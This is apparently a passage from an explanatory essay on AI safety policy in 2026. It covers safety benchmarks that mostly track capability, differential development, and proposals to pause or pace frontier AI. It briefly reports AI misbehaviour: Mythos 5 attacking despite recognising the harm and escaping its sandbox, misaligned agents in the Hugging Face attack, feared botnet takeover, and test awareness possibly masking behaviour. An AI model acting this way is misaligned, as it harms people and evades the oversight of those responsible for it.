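Safety work that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% leaves society $3 billion worse off, because the developer then releases a model it would otherwise have withheld. With these numbers, the valley runs from 10%, where release becomes profitable for the developer, down to 2%, where it becomes good for society. More safety work brings the risk below 2%, so this is an argument against stopping halfway.

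Guest and colleagues suggest licences, so that a regulator can block releases in the valley. Governments could also make developers pay for more of the harm, for instance through compulsory insurance, but making them pay too much can delay useful releases. If the developer had to pay the full $100 billion, it would wait until the risk fell below 1%. At a risk of 1.5%, it would hold back a model whose release would leave society $0.5 billion better off on average, because the developer's profits don't include its users' gains.

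Nobody has shown that a particular AI model is in the valley, because that would require reliable estimates of both the risk and the damage. Fable 5's biology filter shows why the question matters. The filter allowed an earlier release, which was good for users outside biology if the remaining danger was small, but bad for everyone otherwise.

### Safety tests that measure capability

Claims that safety and usefulness go together often rest on benchmarks, and some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked which ones do. They gave each model a capability score that captures about 70% of the variation in results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Then they compared how dozens of models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and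 −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally right | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Calibration error (on MMLU) | Knowing how likely it is to be wrong | 20% |
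| MACHIAVELLI | Not harming others to win a game | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |

For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%. A company that trains a bigger model will therefore do better on the first three benchmarks without any safety work, and can advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

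On the last two, more capable models did worse. They were better at identifying what is right but no better at acting on it. Mythos 5 showed the same gap in 2026, when it could identify that an attack would harm real people and often attacked anyway. The safety problems that growing capability solves require no extra work from developers, so the conflict between safety and speed is mostly about the remaining problems.

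A benchmark that correlates highly with capability across models may still respond to safety training within one model. When researchers increased the alignment of Qwen2.5, its TruthfulQA score rose while its mathematics score fell, which would not happen if TruthfulQA measured only capability. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how accurate probability estimates are. It tracks accuracy almost exactly across different models, but it can still be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model.

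The models in the study are also old, and the negative correlations may not have lasted. For example, Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5. Greater capability is unlikely to explain the drop, since a more capable model should find it easier to get out, but awareness of the test might explain some of it.

### Differential development

If some technologies protect people and others endanger them, the order in which they arrive matters as well as the speed. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This avoids some of the conflict between safety and benefit, because people can work faster on protection without slowing anything else.

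Preparing for a threat in advance has worked in encryption. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic. The US standards institute began looking for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old methods. The new standards then turned out to protect against a different threat. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but that these did not affect the newer standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that US agencies and eight large technology companies are urging everyone to switch quickly. The new standards protect only those who switch, and many had put it off.

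The ability that found those weaknesses is harder to classify as useful or dangerous. A model that is very good at mathematics can prove theorems and check that a new encryption method is sound, but it can also break an old one. Nobody knows how to train it to do the first two without learning the third. It also isn't always obvious in advance whether a piece of research will help safety or capability. Human feedback looked like safety research in 2017, and Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor way to predict which safety benchmarks would merely track capability.

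When the same ability can be used to help or harm, developers can still choose who gets to use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. That gives people time to switch to the new standards, but only until someone else's model finds the same weaknesses.

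## Pausing, slowing and abandoning AI development

A company that withholds a dangerous model gains time only until a rival builds a similar one. Many people therefore want the whole industry to slow down or stop. Depending on the proposal, people might wait a few weeks longer for AI's benefits or never get some of them.

A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable AI. Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance. A conditional ban forbids one kind of AI until stated conditions hold. Abandonment means giving up a capability for good, either by decision or because work meant to resume never does.

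Pausing, slowing and abandoning AI development can all leave existing models unaffected. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* points out that a pause would apply only to the frontier, where a few developers own very large numbers of chips.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that laboratories use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and that governments impose a pause if the laboratories didn't stop voluntarily. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

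Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a worldwide ban with no set end date, under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. *We're Not Ready*, a forum essay, describes an ideal that is almost as broad, a global pause, backed by regulation, on investment in and work on making general AI more capable. The author thinks even decades might not be enough time to prepare, but is less sure that a partial pause would be good.

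The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it. The milder idea of "pacing" AI development takes its name from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026.

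Some people want to give up the most powerful AI altogether. *What if we just didn't build AGI* calls this solution obvious but not easy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). His proposed law would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

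| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What would restart it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause (March 2023 letter) | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period, once safety rules exist |
| Pacing (July 2026 letter, Amodei) | Nothing, but progress slows | As long as safety work needs time | No restart needed |
| Conditional ban (October 2025 statement) | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus and public support |
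| Abandonment (Sanders, on superintelligence) | Development of superintelligence | Permanently | Only a repeal of the law |

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei has published the most detailed plan for slowing down, a plan that would affect the company he runs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) begins with AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

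Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The comparison is a bit too strong. OpenAI and DeepMind developed learning from human feedback in 2017, on much weaker systems. The 2023 letter also asked for outside audits, which developers could have started without waiting for capable agents. Amodei's own plan now includes them. But he is right that researchers can learn far more from today's models.

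Amodei changed his mind because of the pace of AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face. AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. He thinks that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the attack but more capable could do catastrophic damage, and worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that working on alignment for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

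His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and its training, not just its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
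3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, while allowing for the difficulty of checking whether anyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step matters a lot for the rest of the plan, because companies are more likely to race when they can't tell whether their rivals have slowed down.

### Five principles for a law

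At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI and how governments regulate it, so he rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of dice with fixed odds.

The outline has five principles. Parekh notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

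A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Assessments required only at public release would not cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block their release or internal use. Amodei wants a defined procedure for this, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has reason to want one, since it received a 90-minute ultimatum over Fable 5 in June.

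**Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to accept them.

A speed limit would require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human intervention or understanding.

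**Pacing.** The government could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also thinks companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

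In the second essay, Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts the third reason without arguing for it. The criticism is fair because the case for slowing down rests on how little anyone knows about aligning stronger systems. Someone could still accept Amodei's conclusion for the other two reasons.

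Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline. Its waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). Safety and security teams can use the new model during that time. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also stopped general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic moved over 100 more staff to safety and security, including several senior people who had worked on capabilities, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

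### The case for pausing first

The AI Futures Project replied a day later that Anthropic's steps were welcome but far too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

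The group therefore wants to reverse the order, starting with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The two governments would then negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing. So this pause has a condition for restarting work, although a government could argue for years about whether the talks had failed.

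Lifland estimates how long Amodei's measures would delay advances in AI. If every improved model from January 2027 were subject to a wait of 60 to 90 days, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in place throughout, would delay these by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model used for this estimate slightly understates the effect.

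The last figure is so small because only the training run is delayed. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run starts later but with a better design. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with the small figure, because a company can lose a good part of its lead without the field as a whole slowing much.

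These estimates also suggest that the benefits lost to Amodei's speed limit would be modest. By the earlier rule of thumb, a delay of three and a half to five months is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Few people who take the danger seriously could call that delay excessive, though someone who thinks AI carries almost no such risk would still reject it.

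Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that pass capability thresholds. An inspector can count chips, while a threshold requires someone to judge whether safety has kept up, and companies and regulators would often disagree about that. But a cap has to fall over time to have the same effect, because better methods let researchers do more with the same chips.

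### Who opposes slowing down

Several rivals quickly supported Amodei's first essay, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

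Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg thinks each company already has enough reason to train its models safely, partly because it would be liable for harm. Huang, whose company sells chips to nearly all the competing AI developers, thinks market forces are enough and no new laws are needed. Their argument works for harms a company can pay for in full, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt it.

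Opposition also came from outside the laboratories, including from Ravi Kumar S, who published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* in TIME that September. Thompson objects to the moral view he sees behind the proposal. He argues that giving people who may exist in the distant future the same weight as people alive today favours safety so heavily that innovation becomes impossible. He would rather doubt anyone's ability to foresee the future and trust people to solve problems as they arise. But the case for pacing doesn't depend on counting future generations, since Bostrom's calculations often favour waiting even though they count only people already alive.

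Thompson accepts that the companies are sincere about safety, but the political scientist Dave Karpf is more suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that slowed every company equally could protect its lead.

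Anthropic's delays are some evidence of its sincerity, because it gave up part of its lead without restricting anyone else. Amodei has a stake in the outcome, but that is a better reason to keep him from setting the rules than to ignore his argument. His outline would give much of the power to set rules to governments and outside evaluators, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

The White House worried most about China. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" two days after the first essay. In November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. By then he disagreed with Amodei less than he had in September, because Amodei also thinks the United States must stay ahead and wants tight controls on chip exports.

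### Whether a pause would end

A slowdown becomes much worse for claim B's supporters if it can turn into abandonment, because the benefits would then never arrive.

Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people had dismissed the idea of slowing AI development too quickly. She pointed to technologies that people had already held back, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and recombinant DNA. Matuschak, in notes on the essay with the same title, highlights her contrast between the enormous ambition of AI research and the modest efforts to slow it.

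Her list is good evidence that people can slow a technology down, but mixed evidence about whether they start again. Recombinant DNA research resumed within months, but Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, and many countries have kept their bans on human reproductive cloning for decades.

The best argument that AI work would restart after a pause is that so many people would want it to. The reader of *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* expects people to want to lift a pause "once there is really reason to trust the AIs". Hardly anyone makes money from human cloning or needs it to stay alive, while patients, companies and armies all have reasons to want better AI. A government that prolonged a pause without good reason would also have to watch other countries for signs that they had resumed AI work.

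Officials deciding whether to renew a pause would have the same reason as drug regulators to prefer false alarms. A first pause may also make later ones easier. *AI pause the case for ASAP* presents this as an advantage, since governments can't stop development the instant it becomes dangerous and would benefit from practice. But practice would also make it easier to pause again after a false alarm, and a long enough series of pauses would be hard to distinguish from abandoning AI development.

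The number of lives lost to a pause in AI development depends heavily on the chance that a government lifts it in a given year. If the chance is 20%, the pause lasts five years on average and has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of still being in force after ten. If the chance is 2%, the pause lasts 50 years on average and has an 82% chance of still being in force after ten. If the AI that people gave up would have prevented 1% of deaths, the shorter pause would lead to about 3 million more deaths on average, and the longer one to about 31 million.

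A pause that ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it is much less likely to become permanent than one that continues until somebody proves AI is safe. The October 2025 statement is closer to the second kind. It doesn't specify who decides when scientists agree or how much public support is enough, and most American adults already think AI is developing too fast. A law based on it could last for generations without anyone having decided to abandon the technology. The statement's supporters might answer that this would be the right result if nobody found a safe way to build superintelligence.

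Even a small chance of abandonment can outweigh a sizeable gain in safety. Let P be the chance that AI ends in catastrophe without a pause, Δ the amount by which a pause lowers it, and r the chance that work never restarts. If abandonment is worth nothing compared with success, the pause is worthwhile when

(1 − r) × (1 − P + Δ) > 1 − P.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause has a 5% chance of leading people to abandon AI permanently. If abandoning AI would be as bad as the catastrophe, a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 4.2 percentage points. If life without AI would be half as good as life with it, a reduction of just over 1.6 points is enough. Someone who thinks life now is nearly as good as anything AI could offer needs hardly any gain in safety to favor a pause. So people who agree about the danger can still disagree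 about a pause because they differ over how much AI would improve their lives.

### What investors and chips suggest

If a pause frightened investors away, they might not come back when the pause ended. Something similar happened in Britain after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI in 1973. The government withdrew support for AI research at most universities and did not restore large-scale funding until 1983, when it started the Alvey Programme, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project.

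The AI industry is now far larger and harder to abandon. Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, double its revenue a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Companies that had bought its chips would want to use them.

The economic effects of a pause depend largely on what it stops. If companies could still sell access to existing models, they would keep earning money from their chips and save what they now spend on training. Thompson thinks coding agents use so much computing power that customers will need all the data centres under construction. If he is right, investors could get much of their money back without a better model. *We're Not Ready* would also ban investing in advanced AI. Under such a ban, or one on using advanced AI, companies would have to find other uses for their chips or write them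 off, and engineers would leave for other work.

Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its six-week delay, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and The Straits Times put the rise at about 8% in early trading. One morning of trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is much shorter than a real pause, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to end in abandonment. OpenAI's experience also suggests that an interruption need not end that way. It continued developing models after safety failures in 2026 forced it to interrupt training and cancel a release.

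Critics of a pause also expect companies to keep buying chips during it and then use them all at once. If the stock of chips doubled every year, a two-year pause would end with four times as much computing power, and the first models afterwards could be far more capable than any that researchers had studied. This argument nearly contradicts the one about lost investment, because investors would pay for those chips only if they expected work to resume. A pause could lead to abandonment or to a sudden jump in capability, but it is unlikely to lead to both.

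If a pause lasts only months and leaves existing products on sale, the sudden jump seems a more realistic worry than abandonment. Abandonment becomes more likely if the pause outlasts the useful life of the chips, perhaps five years, or if the law also restricts the use of AI. Nobody has tested either prediction, because no government has paused an industry this large while it was growing this fast.

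### Pause to do what?

Sanders quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the Hugging Face agents to support his proposed pause. In a reply that Tech Times UK reprinted, Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" He objected that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover because computing power would continue to build up. He would support a pause just before AI starts to improve itself rapidly, if people used it to ensure the systems involved were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors. In Bostrom's model, the best timing is often similar, with a short pause before deployment.

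Amodei had asked the same question about 2023, and he now has an answer. Researchers can study how current models go wrong, companies can protect their models from theft, and the public can debate how it wants to use the technology. These are reasons for extra time, but they don't show that development should pause. All of this can happen while development continues more slowly, and researchers would then have new models to study as well.

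Whether a pause or pacing is better depends on what limits alignment research. If researchers lack strong models to experiment on, they will run out of new things to learn during a halt, and some of the time will be wasted. If they already have more misbehaviour than they can study, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, even a complete halt would leave them plenty to do. In Gan's model, the benefit also depends heavily on where the freed computing power goes, so a law that stops training but doesn't require companies to do anything with the time could lose much of that benefit.

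### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) addresses the fear of losing to China. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI, and argues that the United States can do this without losing to China because its most important advantage is in computing power, where it leads by about nine to one, rather than in research, where it leads by a few months.

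More computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once and use more AI assistants. Research speeds up less than proportionally because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. On these figures, the American company could cut its research computing to about 29% of its current level and still keep pace with its rival.

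In Parrack's example, China puts half of its computing power into research and the United States matches that amount. The United States could use the rest for safety, security or customers. If China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, China has 0.5 left for running AI and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes that American companies together use only as much for research as China does. If four of them each used that much, the United States would still have 14 times as much left as China.

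Parrack adds that a sprint may not be faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A research lead is also of little use if China can steal the models or copy their methods, so time spent on security protects the lead as well as the public.

The argument depends on the nine-to-one ratio lasting. Parrack considers whether China could pool its chips while American companies compete, and whether export controls might fail. The controls are the bigger uncertainty, since a few years of unrestricted chip sales could remove most of the American advantage. China could also learn from American models without matching American computing power. If American progress slowed, China would have fewer new advances to copy but more time to copy existing ones.

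This kind of pacing also has a limit, because if American companies slow down just enough to match China's speed, AI still advances at China's speed. That might give researchers the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, but getting the many years Lifland thinks necessary would require China to slow down too.

### What had been adopted by December 2026

Companies had made the most progress on bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving them employee-like access, which Huamani describes as including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices, and by the end of November Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work. Evaluators don't slow development themselves, but they could let each company see whether its rivals were keeping their promises. They could also find problems that METR's reviewers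 couldn't look for when they had only Anthropic's written report.

On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines commit Meta and Nvidia to some outside checks even though Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a slowdown. They don't limit how fast any of the six companies may develop AI.

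The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. The channel would be useful for negotiating an agreement on the speed of AI development, though it falls far short of one.

Coordination between companies is legally risky because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They treat the leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone may not prove an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers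 a reason to discourage executives from making one.

In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The same four companies are defendants in another case, which accuses them of agreeing to slow down.
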